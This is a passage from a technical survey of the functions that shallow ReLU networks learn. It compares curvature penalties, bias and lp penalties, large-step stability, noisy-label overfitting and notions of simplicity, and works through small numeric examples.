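- It is straight between neighbouring points that turn in opposite directions, and on both sides of a point where the joining lines continue straight.
- Where a run of neighbouring points turns the same way, it bends only that way, and it stays between the linear spline and the extensions of the joining lines on either side of the run.

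In the four-point example, every convex curve from $(1,0)$ to $(2,1)$ inside the triangle with its third corner at $(1.5, 0)$ is therefore a minimiser, if one includes infinitely wide networks. The prediction at 1.5 can be anything from 0 to 0.5. For the five alternating points in Jin and Montúfar's experiments, the linear spline is the only minimiser because it bends up, then down, then up. A wide network with only its output weights trained fits the same points with a smooth curve.

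Savarese and colleagues found such ties in trained networks. They fitted ten points with networks of 20 and 100 units, using a very small weight-decay penalty. Both networks reached the minimum cost of 4.35 but computed different functions, so weight decay had narrowed down the possible functions but not to a single one.

### What happens when biases count

A small change in the cost breaks the ties. Boursier and Flammarion (2023), in *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity*, add the squared biases $b_k^2$ to the sum. After rescaling, a unit costs $|a_k|\sqrt{w_k^2 + b_k^2}$. Since $b_k = -w_kc_k$, this is its absolute slope change times $\sqrt{1 + c_k^2}$. If the straight line is free, the cost of a function becomes

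$$\int \sqrt{1+x^2}\;|f''(x)|\,dx .$$

In the four-point example, the penalty is now $\sqrt2 + \sqrt5 \approx 3.650$ for the two kinks and $2\sqrt{3.25} \approx 3.606$ for the single kink. The weight $\sqrt{1+x^2}$ is a strictly convex function of position, so merging two bends in the same direction at their average position always lowers the penalty. Such bends stay separate only when merging them would make the function miss a data point.

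Boursier and Flammarion prove that the minimiser is always unique and has at most $n-1$ kinks for $n$ data points. They also prove that it has the fewest kinks of any fit, provided the data contain no six consecutive points joined by lines whose slopes keep increasing or keep decreasing. Without that condition, the minimiser can have more kinks than necessary, as the points $(\pm1, 1)$, $(\pm2, 3)$ and $(\pm3, 6)$ show. Only one fit has just two kinks. Its slope increases by 3 at each of $\pm\tfrac43$, and its penalty is 10. A fit with three kinks, whose slope increases by 2 at each of $-1.5$, 0 and 1.5, has a penalty of only about 9.21, because a kink at zero adds little to the penalty.

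The preference also depends on where the data lie. Moving the four-point example ten units to the right shrinks the gap between one kink and two from 0.045 to about 0.0002. A penalty this weak might have an effect only after very long training.

Boursier and Flammarion compared the two penalties in 200-unit networks without a free line. When the biases were penalised, the trained function had two kinks, the fewest that could fit the data. When they were not, the breakpoints were scattered, and the function had one nearly smooth bend and an extra kink. With small initial weights, both penalties gave functions with few kinks, and Boursier and Flammarion attribute this to the implicit bias of training.

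Del Grande, Brune and Carioni (2026), in *A Dual Certificate Approach to Sparsity in Infinite-Width Shallow Neural Networks*, prove that, with biases counted, every minimiser has finitely many distinct units, for any number of inputs. Rescale each unit so that its input weights and bias form a vector of length 1. Optimality then assigns a number $p_j$ to each data point, and a unit can be part of a minimiser only if

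$$\Big|\sum_j p_j\max(0,\; w\cdot x_j + b)\Big|$$

reaches its largest possible value, which is 1. Among units that are on at the same data points, the sum inside the bars is linear in $(w, b)$. A linear function that is not constant has a single highest and a single lowest point on a sphere, so each on-off pattern allows only a few units. With one input and free biases, the unit vectors no longer form a circle. The sum is then a linear function of the breakpoint, and it can stay at its maximum across an entire gap. This is how the four-point example gets its ties.

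Del Grande and colleagues also give conditions under which the number of units stays the same when the labels contain a little noise and the penalty is small.

### Penalties that favour fewer kinks

Another way to break the ties is to make one large bend cheaper than several small ones. Nakhleh and Nowak (2025), in *Global Minimizers of $\ell^p$-Regularized Objectives Yield the Sparsest ReLU Neural Networks*, replace the cost by

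$$\sum_{k=1}^n |a_k w_k|^p, \qquad 0 < p < 1,$$

again with a free line. With $p = \tfrac12$, two bends of 1 cost 2 and a single bend of 2 costs only 1.41.

For one input, they prove that every minimiser of this cost also has the least total absolute curvature, so the minimisers are all among the functions that Hanin described. With $m$ data points, a minimiser needs at most $m - 2$ units. For any data, the minimiser has the fewest kinks of any fit when $p$ is small enough. In the six-point example, the minimiser for every $p$ below 1 is the fit with two kinks, which does not minimise the bias penalty.

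| Fit to the four points | Value at 1.5 | Total absolute curvature | Cost with biases counted | Cost with $p = \tfrac12$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinks at 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 3.650 | 2 |
| Smooth arc from 1 to 2 | 0.25 | 2 | 3.620 | infinite |
| One kink at 1.5 | 0 | 2 | 3.606 | 1.41 |
| Natural cubic spline | 0.35 | 2.4 | 4.428 | infinite |

How small $p$ must be depends on the data, and Nakhleh and Nowak know of no efficient way to calculate it. Their theorems describe the global minimum of an objective with many local minima, so training is not guaranteed to find it. In their experiments, a method that repeatedly reweights an absolute-value penalty found the sparsest fit to a small one-input data set at $p = 0.4$. Networks trained without a penalty or with ordinary weight decay used many more units. With several inputs, the theorem for small $p$ concerns the number of non-zero input weights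 and biases instead of the number of kinks, and Nakhleh and Nowak do not show that the minimisers also have the smallest sum of absolute values.

### Classification

In classification, each label is $1$ or $-1$, and the output only has to be at least $1$ where the label is $1$ and at most $-1$ where it is $-1$. In *Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification*, Drabik, Lewis and colleagues (2026) describe all the minimum-norm functions that meet these constraints when the input is one-dimensional. They assume that the label switches at least three times along the input axis, and that zero lies between the first two runs of equal labels and the last two.

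With free biases, a minimiser equals exactly $1$ or $-1$ at the two points on either side of each switch. It bends only within the runs between switches, downwards where the label is $1$ and upwards where it is $-1$. Many functions usually meet these conditions. If the norm includes the biases, the minimiser is unique and has exactly one kink in each of these runs, the fewest possible. Unlike in regression, this result requires no condition on long runs.

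A direct connection affects the search for minimisers here, although it does not change the minimisers themselves. Drabik and colleagues prove that with a direct connection, every weight setting that satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum is a global minimum. Without one, this can fail. For the inputs $-2$, $-1$, $1$ and $2$ with labels $1$, $-1$, $1$ and $-1$, the minimum of the objective is 6, but the first-order conditions also hold on flat regions where the objective is 7 and 11.

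They also studied the logistic loss with a small weight-decay penalty and free biases. Within each run, all the kinks then lie in a single gap between neighbouring inputs, so most of the minimum-cost functions can't be limits as the penalty goes to zero. The logistic loss is lower for larger correct outputs, so among the minimum-cost functions it favours those that are as far from zero as possible at every data point. Squared error can't distinguish between perfect fits, because they all have zero error.

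### Several inputs

With several inputs, a unit contributes $|a_k|\,\|w_k\|$ to the penalty, and the smallest penalty for a function is the integral of $|\beta(\theta, c)|$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the folds that the Radon transform recovers. Ongie and colleagues call this integral the *R-norm*, and related papers call it a *variation norm*. The formula again assumes that the linear part is not penalised. A function that varies in only one direction has the same R-norm with any number of inputs. The cubic spline in the first input, for instance, always has an R-norm of 3, whereas its squared penalty is infinite with four or more inputs. Halving the radius of a bump of fixed height doubles its R-norm in every dimension. With two or more inputs, however, a typical piecewise linear function that is zero outside a bounded region has an infinite R-norm. Ongie and colleagues also give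 a function of two inputs that a three-layer network can produce with a finite penalty, but no two-layer network can. They show that no kernel has this norm. For example, two hinges in different places each have an R-norm of 1, and their sum and difference both have an R-norm of 2. In a kernel norm, the squared norms of the sum and difference would add up to 4, but here they add up to 8.

### Training from small weights

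Gradient descent without a penalty can sometimes reach these functions too. If all the weights start close to zero, the conserved quantity $a_k^2 - w_k^2 - b_k^2$ stays close to zero, so $|a_k|$ stays close to $\sqrt{w_k^2 + b_k^2}$. This balance minimises each unit's sum of squares, $a_k^2 + w_k^2 + b_k^2$, for the bend the unit makes. But the network could still combine the units in a way that makes their total larger than necessary.

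Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion proved in *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks* that gradient descent with infinitely small steps reaches zero error if the input vectors are perpendicular to one another, the two layers start balanced, and the initial weights are small enough. They also proved that, in this setting, as the initial weights shrink towards zero, the trained weights approach a perfect fit with the smallest sum of squares across both layers.

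The proof divides training into four phases. At first the weights stay tiny while the units rotate towards a few directions. One group of aligned units then grows until it fits all the positive labels, while the others hardly change. A second group does the same for the negative labels, and finally the remaining error shrinks exponentially. For input vectors of length 1 and the labels 3, 4 and $-2$, the limit is equivalent to two units. One fits both positive labels, and half the sum of its squared weights is $\sqrt{3^2+4^2} = 5$. The other fits the negative label and adds 2, for a total of 7. Using a separate unit for each point would give a total of 9.

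The assumptions are restrictive. The theorem requires the input vectors to be mutually perpendicular, but with one input and a bias, the vectors $(x_j, 1)$ lie in a plane, where at most two can be. The theorem therefore does not cover even the three-point example. At least one unit with a positive output weight must also start active at all the positively labelled points, and at least one with a negative output weight must start active at all the negatively labelled points. With random Gaussian weights and 20 positive labels, only about one unit in two million meets the condition for the positive labels.

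The result doesn't hold in general for inputs that aren't perpendicular, although Boursier and colleagues believed it would, apart from some degenerate cases. Boursier and Flammarion cite counterexamples by Vardi and Shamir in 2021 and by Chistikov, Englert and Lazić in 2023, in which training tends to reach a fit with fewer units than the fit with the smallest weights. Small weights and few kinks often go together, so it is hard to tell from experiments which of them training tends towards.

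Hanin notes that an earlier analysis of stochastic gradient descent with random noise added to the labels found exactly his set of functions, given some assumptions about the derivative of the ReLU at zero. That analysis had no weight-decay term.

In classification, where the starting weights matter less, existing theorems show that the direction of the weights approaches one that satisfies the first-order conditions for the smallest norm. Drabik and colleagues observe that these theorems do not apply to networks with a direct connection, because rescaling all the weights of such a network does not simply rescale its output. But the guarantee that these conditions imply a global minimum requires a direct connection, so the two results together do not prove that training finds the classifier with the smallest weight norm.

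### Large step sizes

The step size also limits the total absolute curvature. Training all the weights involves a step-size limit similar to the one for training the output weights. Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ can settle at a minimum only if the largest eigenvalue of the error's second-derivative matrix there is at most $2/\eta$. Researchers call these minima *stable*, and fewer minima are stable at larger step sizes.

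Stability limits the bends because this eigenvalue grows with the weights. The size of each layer's weights sets how sensitive the output is to the other layer's, so no rescaling can make a strongly bending unit insensitive to both. Mulayoff and colleagues turned this into a bound in 2021. Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*, state it for half the average squared error: a stable minimum that fits the data perfectly satisfies

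$$\int |f''(x)|\,g(x)\,dx \;\le\; \frac1\eta - \frac12 .$$

The weight $g(x)$ depends only on the inputs in the data. It is the smaller of two numbers, one for the data on each side of $x$. The number for the right-hand side is

$$\Pr(X > x)^2\;\,\mathbb{E}[X - x \mid X > x]\,\sqrt{1 + \mathbb{E}[X \mid X > x]^2} ,$$

where $X$ is a randomly chosen data input. The weight is largest in the middle of the data and falls to zero at the edges, where a unit can be on at only a few data points and hardly affects the average error.

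For the inputs $-1$, 0 and 1, this gives $g(x) = \tfrac{\sqrt2}{9}(1 - |x|)$ between the outer points. Every perfect fit to the labels 0, 1 and 0 has a weighted total of at least $2\sqrt2/9 \approx 0.31$, so gradient descent with a step size above about 1.23 cannot settle on one, except possibly at weight settings where the error is not twice differentiable. The tent, the cubic spline and the parabola all have exactly this total, so the bound does not favour kinks over smooth bends. The bound limits how much the function can bend, but training need not find the function that bends least.

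Qiao and colleagues extend the bound to networks that do not fit the data perfectly, by adding a term that grows with the square root of the training error. They then show that large step sizes can prevent a network from fitting noise. For $m$ evenly spaced inputs with independent Gaussian noise as labels, every perfect fit has a weighted total of order $m^2$. A stable perfect fit therefore requires a step size of order $1/m^2$ or less, however wide the network is.

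In one experiment, they trained networks of 100 units on 30 noisy samples of a tent-shaped function. A step size of 0.4 gave a function with few kinks, while 0.01 gave a more irregular one. The units changed greatly during training, so the kernel theory does not describe these runs. The theorems do not show whether gradient descent reaches a stable minimum with low error, or how long that would take.

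The limit on bending becomes much weaker as the number of input dimensions $d$ grows. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) derives the corresponding bound on a weighted variation norm. For inputs spread uniformly over a ball of radius 1, the weight on a fold at distance $t$ from the centre behaves like $(1-t)^{d+2}$. Halfway to the edge, this is $1/8$ for $d=1$ and $1/4096$ for $d=10$. A network can therefore have very large bends near the edge and still be stable. A high-dimensional ball also has room for a huge number of these folds, each cutting off a different small group of data points. Liang and colleagues call the result *neural shattering*.

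They use these folds to prove that, for $d > 1$, the worst-case squared error for functions within the bound cannot shrink faster than $m^{-2/(d+1)}$. With ten inputs, halving this error requires about 45 times as much data. Weight decay avoids this weakness because its penalty on a fold does not depend on how many data points the fold cuts off.

Shattering also appeared in trained networks. Liang and colleagues fitted 512 noisy samples of a linear function of ten inputs with networks of 2,048 units. With a step size of 0.9 and no weight decay, each unit was active on at most about 10% of the data but kept large weights, and the mean squared error was about 1.1. With weight decay and a step size of 0.01, every unit stayed active and the error was 0.055. The two runs differ in step size and weight decay, so they do not isolate the effect of either, but the rarely active units with large weights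 in the first run match the construction in the proof.

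## In what sense the learned functions are simple

Researchers often describe the functions that training finds as simple. Jin and Montúfar, for example, conclude that gradient descent is biased towards smooth functions. "Simple" can mean that a function has little squared curvature, few straight pieces, little high-frequency oscillation, or a short description, such as a brief formula or computer program. The simplest function through even the three points $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ can depend on which meaning we use.

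| Fit on $[-1,1]$ | Squared curvature | Straight pieces |
|---|---|---|
| $1-\lvert x\rvert$ | infinite | 2 |
| $1-1.5x^2+0.5\lvert x\rvert^3$ | 6 | none |
| $1-x^2$ | 8 | none |
| $1-x^2+5\sin(5\pi x)$ | about 1,520,000 | none |

The tent has the fewest pieces and the largest squared curvature. The oscillating curve's formula is only a little longer than the parabola's, but its squared curvature is about 190,000 times as large.

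### What the output-weight result implies

When training effectively changes only the output weights, the result guarantees the first kind of simplicity, with some qualifications. The penalty applies to the change from the initial function, weights curvature by $1/\zeta(x)$, and in an ordinary network also includes the slope and offset terms. The learned function has the lowest penalty only among functions that fit the data, so it can still bend a great deal if the data require it.

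The penalty on squared curvature spreads each bend over many small kinks, so it does not favour functions with few straight pieces. Penalising the weights of both layers leads instead to a penalty on absolute curvature, which allows sharp corners, but favouring functions with few corners often requires an extra penalty on the biases.

A preference for low frequencies does follow. Suppose $\zeta$ is constant and $g$ is a function that dies away at both ends, with Fourier transform $\hat g(\omega)$. Differentiating twice multiplies the component at frequency $\omega$ by $-\omega^2$, so Parseval's theorem gives

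$$\int g''(x)^2\,dx = \frac{1}{2\pi}\int \omega^4\,|\hat g(\omega)|^2\,d\omega .$$

Doubling the frequency of an oscillation while keeping its height multiplies its squared penalty by 16, but its absolute penalty only by 4. For $d$ inputs, Jin and Montúfar's formula for a constant penalty replaces $\omega^4$ with $\|\xi\|^{d+3}$, so with ten inputs the factor is 8,192. The same preference for low frequencies appears in the random-feature kernel, which has larger eigenvalues for broad patterns. If $\zeta$ varies, the preference also varies from place to place, and a sharp bend can add little to the penalty where breakpoints are dense.

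Nothing in the result favours short descriptions. The penalty depends only on the graph, whatever the length of its formula.

### Effective capacity

Jin and Montúfar count how many numbers it takes to specify the learned function. They use *effective capacity* to mean the set of functions that a network can produce after training. They describe this set, relative to the initial function, as a space of splines whose dimension is on the order of the number of training examples, regardless of the number of weights.

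By the kernel formula, training on fixed inputs adds a weighted sum of $m$ fixed curves to the initial function, where $m$ is the number of data points. Changing the labels changes only the $m$ coefficients. With 10 data points and 10,000 hidden units, the network has 30,001 weights, but 10 coefficients determine the learned function. The number would still be 10 with a million hidden units, which explains why widening the network need not make its fit wilder.

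This simplicity does not explain why the fit should predict well. A family with $m$ free coefficients can match any $m$ labels, including random ones. Good prediction also requires the target to be close to a function with a small penalty. If the initial function is random, its thousands of small kinks also remain in the fit, and describing them takes far more than $m$ numbers.

### A step

The learned function can overshoot where the labels step from one value to another. For six points at $0, 1, \dots, 5$ with labels 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, a constant $\zeta$ and a free straight line, the network that trains its output weights learns the natural cubic spline. Its curvature at the six points is $0$, $-6/11$, $24/11$, $-24/11$, $6/11$ and $0$. The curve dips to $-0.109$ between $x=1$ and $x=2$, where both labels are 0, and by symmetry rises to 1.109 on the other side of the step. A sharp turn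 from flat to steep would have a large integrated squared curvature, and dipping first spreads the turn over a longer distance.

More data do not remove the overshoot. On a finer grid the same shape reappears at a smaller scale, so the overshoot gets narrower, but its height settles at 10.8% of the step. If the labels are probabilities or concentrations, the network can predict impossible values next to a step.

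Minimising the absolute cost gives a better result in this case. The linear spline through the data turns up at $x=2$, turns down at $x=3$ and continues straight at $x=1$ and $x=4$. By Hanin's description of the minimisers, it is therefore the only one, and it stays between 0 and 1.

### A sine wave beyond the data

If $\sin x$ is sampled densely from 0 to $4\pi$, the cubic spline follows the sine closely within that range. Beyond that range, the spline continues as a straight line with a slope of about 1, so one period later, at $6\pi$, its value is about 6.28, while the sine is 0.

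A person who recognises the pattern would continue the wave, because "$\sin x$" is a short rule. But each further period would add $\pi$ to the squared penalty and 4 to the absolute penalty, whereas a straight line adds nothing to either. The preference for low frequencies doesn't favour continuing the wave either, because it penalises oscillation even at a single frequency. No finite ReLU network of this kind can continue the wave forever, however one trains it, because its graph is a straight line beyond its last breakpoint.

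### A line with small errors

The opposite difficulty arises when the rule is simple but the labels are slightly wrong. Suppose 101 points are spaced evenly on $[0,1]$, with labels alternately 0.001 above and below a straight line. The line has no curvature, but the cubic spline through the points has a squared penalty of about 4,800, and the linear spline has a total absolute curvature of about 40. Halving the spacing multiplies the squared penalty by 16 and the total absolute curvature by 4.

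Away from the ends, the cubic spline stays within 0.001 of the line, but its slope is wrong by up to 0.3. The spline minimises curvature only among functions that reproduce every label, errors included, so an exact fit can't recover the line. Early stopping or a weight penalty can come much closer because both allow the function to miss the labels.

### One direction among many

A function of several inputs may vary along only one direction. The squared penalty is poorly suited to such functions because of the smoothness it requires in high dimensions. The R-norm, which is the absolute penalty for several inputs, does not grow for these functions as inputs are added. But *Intrinsic dimensionality and generalization properties of the R-norm inductive bias*, by Ardeshir, Hsu and Sanford, shows that minimizing the R-norm can still produce a function that varies along several directions, even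 when a function of one direction fits the data.

Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, each 1 or $-1$, and its label is the product of the numbers. The label is called the *parity* of the list because it tells whether the number of $-1$s is even or odd. The sum of the list determines its parity, so a zigzag function of the sum fits all $2^d$ examples. This function varies in only one direction, but it has to bend at every possible sum except the smallest and largest. For $d=100$ it has 99 bends, each changing the slope along that direction by 20, so its R-norm is 1,980.

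A rescaled average of many short zigzags fits the labels with a smaller R-norm. Each short zigzag is a function of a signed sum of the 100 inputs, with one choice of sign for each input. It equals the correct label when the signed sum lies between $-6$ and 6, and zero when the sum lies well outside that range. For any input vector, about 52% of the sign choices put the signed sum in the range, so averaging over all choices gives the correct label times about 0.52. This factor is the same for every input vector, so dividing by it gives an exact fit. Each short zigzag has an R-norm of 160, so the rescaled average has an R-norm of at most about 310, less than a sixth of the single long zigzag's.

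Ardeshir and colleagues prove that the gap widens with $d$. The smallest R-norm of any fit grows like $d$, while a fit that varies in only one direction has an R-norm at least of order $d^{3/2}$, even if it is allowed an error on each label of up to a fixed amount below $1/2$. The minimiser therefore varies in many directions, even though a function of one direction can fit the data.

This also harms prediction, even though the parity rule takes only one sentence to describe. On a random sample of fewer than about $d^2/\sqrt{\log d}$ inputs, with probability at least one half, every R-norm minimiser has a mean squared error close to 1, no better than always answering zero, whereas methods designed for parities learn them exactly from a number of examples proportional to $d$.

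### Prediction from exact labels

On smoother targets, both costs lead to good predictions when the labels contain no errors. For the absolute cost with one input, Hanin assumes a target whose slope never exceeds $L$ in size and $m$ evenly spaced inputs on $[0,1]$. Every minimiser is within $2L/m$ of the target everywhere, because no minimiser is steeper than the steepest line joining neighbouring data points, and those lines have slopes of at most $L$ in size. With $L=1$ and 1,000 points, the error is at most 0.002. Randomly placed inputs add a factor of order $\log m$, because the largest gap between them is longer. Apart from constants, no method can do better with only this information about the target.

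That argument fails for the squared cost, because the spline can be steeper than the data. In the step example its steepest slope is 1.18, compared with 1 for the joining line. For this cost, the error rates known for kernel methods suggest how fast the error shrinks as data are added. *Minimum-Norm Interpolation in Weighted Variation Spaces* (Li, Shi and Zhou, 2026) summarises these rates in terms of the *fill distance* $h$, the largest distance from any point of the region to its nearest data point. If the target has $\beta$ square-integrable derivatives and the points are fairly evenly spaced, the root-mean-square error is of order $h^\beta$, for $\beta$ up to the smoothness that the kernel norm itself requires. These theorems concern kernels that depend only on the difference between inputs, which is not exactly true of the ReLU kernel. But for a constant penalty the ReLU kernel's norm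 measures the same kind of smoothness, so one would expect the same rates. With one input the limit is $\beta = 2$, at which ten times as many points would reduce the error about a hundredfold.

Li, Shi and Zhou's own theorem concerns a weighted absolute cost. The inputs lie in a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions, and a unit whose fold lies at signed distance $t$ along its direction costs its usual amount times

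$$(1-t)^{(d+2)/4}.$$

Units that are active only in a small cap near the edge therefore add little to the penalty. If the target has a finite penalty and $h$ is small enough, every minimum-penalty fit has a root-mean-square error of at most a constant times $h^{3/4}$. The same rate holds for any fit whose penalty is at most a fixed multiple of the target's, so training does not have to find the exact minimum.

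The rate cannot be improved in general if every data point is at least a distance proportional to $h$ from the edge. A hinge that starts between the outermost data points and the edge is zero at every data point, so the data give no information about it. If it starts at distance $h$ from the edge and has a cost of 1, its root-mean-square size is of order $h^{3/4}$.

The exponent does not depend on $d$, but the number of points needed to reach a given fill distance in a ball does. Halving the error requires a fill distance about 2.5 times smaller, which takes about 2.5 times as many points when $d = 1$ and about 10,000 times as many when $d = 10$.

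These theorems assume exact fits of minimum cost. Park, Pelakh and Wojtowytsch, in *Minimum norm interpolation by perceptra*, instead study networks that minimise squared error plus weight decay, again an absolute cost. For exact labels from a target with R-norm $R$, $m$ random inputs, width $n$ and decay strength $\lambda$, the mean squared error is at most of order

$$\frac{R^2}{n} + \frac{R^2\log m}{\sqrt m} + \lambda R .$$

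The penalty must go to zero, but more slowly than both $1/n$ and $\log m/\sqrt m$. The theorem also covers regions without data, where the networks approach functions that extend the target at the smallest possible cost. Different sequences of networks may approach different extensions. For example, if the data determine $|x|$ everywhere outside $(-1,1)$, any convex curve that joins the two halves has the minimum cost of 2. Like the other results on weight costs, the theorem assumes that training finds a global minimum of the objective.

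### Prediction from noisy labels

Suppose each label contains an independent error with variance $\sigma^2$. An exact fit reproduces these errors at the data points. Between the points, on an evenly spaced grid, the squared error due to noise averages $0.67\sigma^2$ for the linear spline and $0.87\sigma^2$ for the cubic spline. More data do not reduce either number. Mallinar and colleagues call this *tempered* overfitting, as distinct from *benign* overfitting, where the error goes to zero, and *catastrophic* overfitting, where it grows without bound.

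Unevenly spaced inputs can make the fit much worse, especially under the squared cost. Take inputs $-1$, $-0.005$, $0.005$ and $1$ with labels $0$, $-0.5$, $0.5$ and $0$. The two middle labels force a slope of about 100. Reversing that slope quickly would greatly increase the squared cost, so the natural cubic spline climbs to 19.4 before it returns to zero. The absolute cost gives the linear spline, which never exceeds 0.5. *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks* (Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir, 2023) cites proofs that when the labels are noisy, exact fits that minimize the kernel norm, which is the squared cost, do not converge to the true function in any fixed dimension.

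For the absolute cost, the answer depends on how one measures the error. Joshi, Vardi and Srebro (2023), in *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, study random inputs on $[0,1]$ and a cost that includes the biases, with a free straight line. They average the $p$-th power of the absolute error:

- For $p$ from 1 up to but not including 2, the average stays within a factor of order $1/(2-p)$ of the noise level, with probability approaching 1.
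- For $p = 2$ and above, which includes squared error, it grows beyond every bound. They prove this for Gaussian noise around a target of zero.

The difference comes from spikes. Suppose four neighbouring points are $(0,0)$, $(0.01,1)$, $(0.11,1)$ and $(0.12,0)$, and the data turn upwards on either side of them. The penalty on biases merges the two downward bends into one. The lines through the first two and the last two points, with slopes of 100 and $-100$, therefore continue until they meet at a height of 6, although no label exceeds 1.

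Such a spike needs a longer gap with a short gap on each side. The chance that both short gaps are less than a small fraction $u$ of the usual length is about $u^2$, and the spike's height is then about $1/u$. The average height is therefore finite, but the average squared height is infinite. Under the squared cost, one short gap is enough, which has a chance of about $u$, so by the same rough count even the average height is infinite.

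With evenly spaced inputs, the problem disappears for the absolute cost. A spike can then at most double the height of the data, and Joshi and colleagues prove that overfitting is tempered for every fixed $p$. If the biases are free, the linear spline is again among the minimisers, and its overfitting is tempered for every $p$ even with random inputs. Catastrophic overfitting therefore depends on noise, uneven spacing, squared error and the choice among tied minimisers. Joshi and colleagues also find that the expected error over all training sets is infinite even for $p=1$, because in rare samples the two points at one end nearly coincide and the line through them extends to the edge.

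The height of a spike matters less in classification, where only the sign of the output counts. Kornowski and colleagues set every true label to 1 and flip each training label with probability $q$. They study networks that satisfy the first-order conditions for fitting the training labels with the smallest sum of squared weights and biases. With one-dimensional inputs and large samples, overfitting is tempered. Such a network misclassifies a share of new inputs that lies between constant multiples of $q^5$ and $\sqrt q$, and if the network is also a local minimum, the share is proportional to $q$.

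Fitting flipped labels can be benign in high dimensions. Suppose the inputs lie on a sphere, $q$ is small enough, and the dimension is larger than roughly the square of the number of examples. Then the error goes to zero if the network's squared norm is within a certain factor of the minimum. Random inputs in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so making the output positive almost everywhere through the biases and correcting it separately at each flipped example takes a smaller norm than fitting each correct label separately. These corrections hardly affect new inputs. The proof relies on the true label being constant, so it doesn't show that noise is harmless for a target that varies.

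Giving up the exact fit avoids these problems in any dimension. Li, Liu and Shi (2026), in *Shallow ReLU^s Networks in L^p-Type and Sobolev Spaces*, analyse noisy regression with a penalty on the absolute cost. For targets of finite cost and a well-chosen penalty, the squared error is of order

$$m^{-(d+3)/(2d+3)}\log m ,$$

which is the best possible rate up to the logarithm. For one input the power is $m^{-4/5}$, the same as for early stopping under the squared cost. The advantage of the absolute cost appears with more inputs. Its class of targets includes single hinges and other functions of one direction, which kernel methods struggle to learn.

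### Short descriptions and random weights

Chris Mingard and colleagues give a different account of simplicity. They argue that if one draws a network's weights at random, the frequently occurring functions have short descriptions. They also argue that stochastic gradient descent finds each function that fits the data perfectly about as often as that function appears among the random draws that fit the data.

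For a network that trains only its output weights, the second claim is exactly true if the initial output weights are independent normal variables with mean zero and equal variance. Training adds the smallest correction that makes the initial function fit the data. By a standard property of normal distributions, the trained function then has the same distribution, for a given first layer, as a randomly drawn function that happens to fit the data. The average of these functions is the minimum-norm fit, but individual draws are rougher because they keep the initial function's kinks between the data points. Random drawing and gradient descent therefore agree in this model, but the kernel biases both toward small curvature, and neither continues the sine wave.

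The first claim is also weaker than it may sound, because one simple function can be more likely than any single complex function even when most draws are complex. If a million complex functions are each a thousandth as likely as the simple one, a draw is a thousand times as likely to be complex as simple.

A short description does not make a function likely either. Consider a single unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1, that outputs 1 when $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$ is positive and 0 otherwise. If $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$ are uniform between $-1$ and 1, the probability that the unit outputs 1 for every input is $13/48$. It computes "or" with probability $2/48$ and "and" with probability $1/48$, although these two rules are equally short. It never computes "exactly one of the two", another short rule. Mingard and colleagues claim only that likely functions are simple, and they regard the identity function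 as simple but unlikely.

Simplicity is also hard to measure. The length of the shortest program for a function, its *Kolmogorov complexity*, is impossible to compute in general, so experiments use substitutes, such as how much a compression program shortens the list of the function's outputs. A network may tend to learn functions that are simple by one substitute but not by another.

### Tasks that need complex functions

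Whether any of these preferences helps depends on the task. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues tested this by replacing the ReLU with activation functions learned for each dataset. An inner loop trained a network with a fixed activation function, and an outer loop adjusted the activation function's shape to improve accuracy on held-out data. They measured complexity as the total rise and fall of the network's output along straight paths between training inputs. This measures slope, so a steep straight line counts as complex even though it has no curvature.

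On four image-classification datasets, the learned activations hardly improved on the ReLU. When the search started from a ReLU, it ended close to the GeLU, a smooth variant already in wide use. But when the same networks had to output the class number as a quantity, learned activations gave clearly better accuracy and more complex functions. On 16 tabular datasets, ordinary ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, and learned activations closed the gap. A small change in a table entry, such as the day of the week, can change the answer abruptly, and a preference for smooth functions makes such jumps harder to learn.

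The experiments used networks with up to four hidden layers and trained all their weights, so they test neither the squared nor the absolute cost directly. On one image dataset, ReLUs and learned activations reached different accuracies at the same measured complexity, so the experiments also don't show that complexity is the only thing that affects accuracy.

### Deeper networks

For deeper networks, no equivalent of the curvature penalty is known, and the evidence concerns particular consequences of small weights. Kornowski and colleagues repeated their noisy classification experiment with three layers of weights, 1,000 units per hidden layer and 500 examples. As the input dimension grew, overfitting shifted gradually from tempered to benign, much as it did with two layers. This suggests that the effect of dimension is not limited to networks with one hidden layer, at least when the true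 label is constant.

*Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* (El Harzli, Nam and colleagues, 2026) studies the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights across all layers. This sum is the deep counterpart of the absolute cost. The paper examines whether the fit is *stable*, meaning that replacing one training example rarely changes a prediction by much. Stable methods predict about as well on new data as on their training data.

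Their theorem assumes that some network with weights of bounded size $B$ per layer can fit the data, that the early layers are already stable, and that the next weight matrix is close to *rank one*, so that it passes on essentially a single number. The whole network is then stable, because the later layers receive little more than that number and minimizing the norm keeps it away from zero. They also construct a case in which the early layers are stable but the next matrix is not close to rank one, and the full network's predictions change by a fixed amount however large the sample is.

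The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. If a network has $L$ layers and the matrix at layer $k$ is nearly rank-one, the bound on the change grows at least like $B^{2L-k+1}$. With $B=2$, $L=5$ and $k=2$, this factor is 512. The theorem also assumes a procedure that returns the global minimum. El Harzli and colleagues justify this by citing convergence theorems for gradient descent, but those theorems concern classification losses and guarantee only the first-order conditions for a minimum. A network can satisfy these conditions without being even a local minimum.
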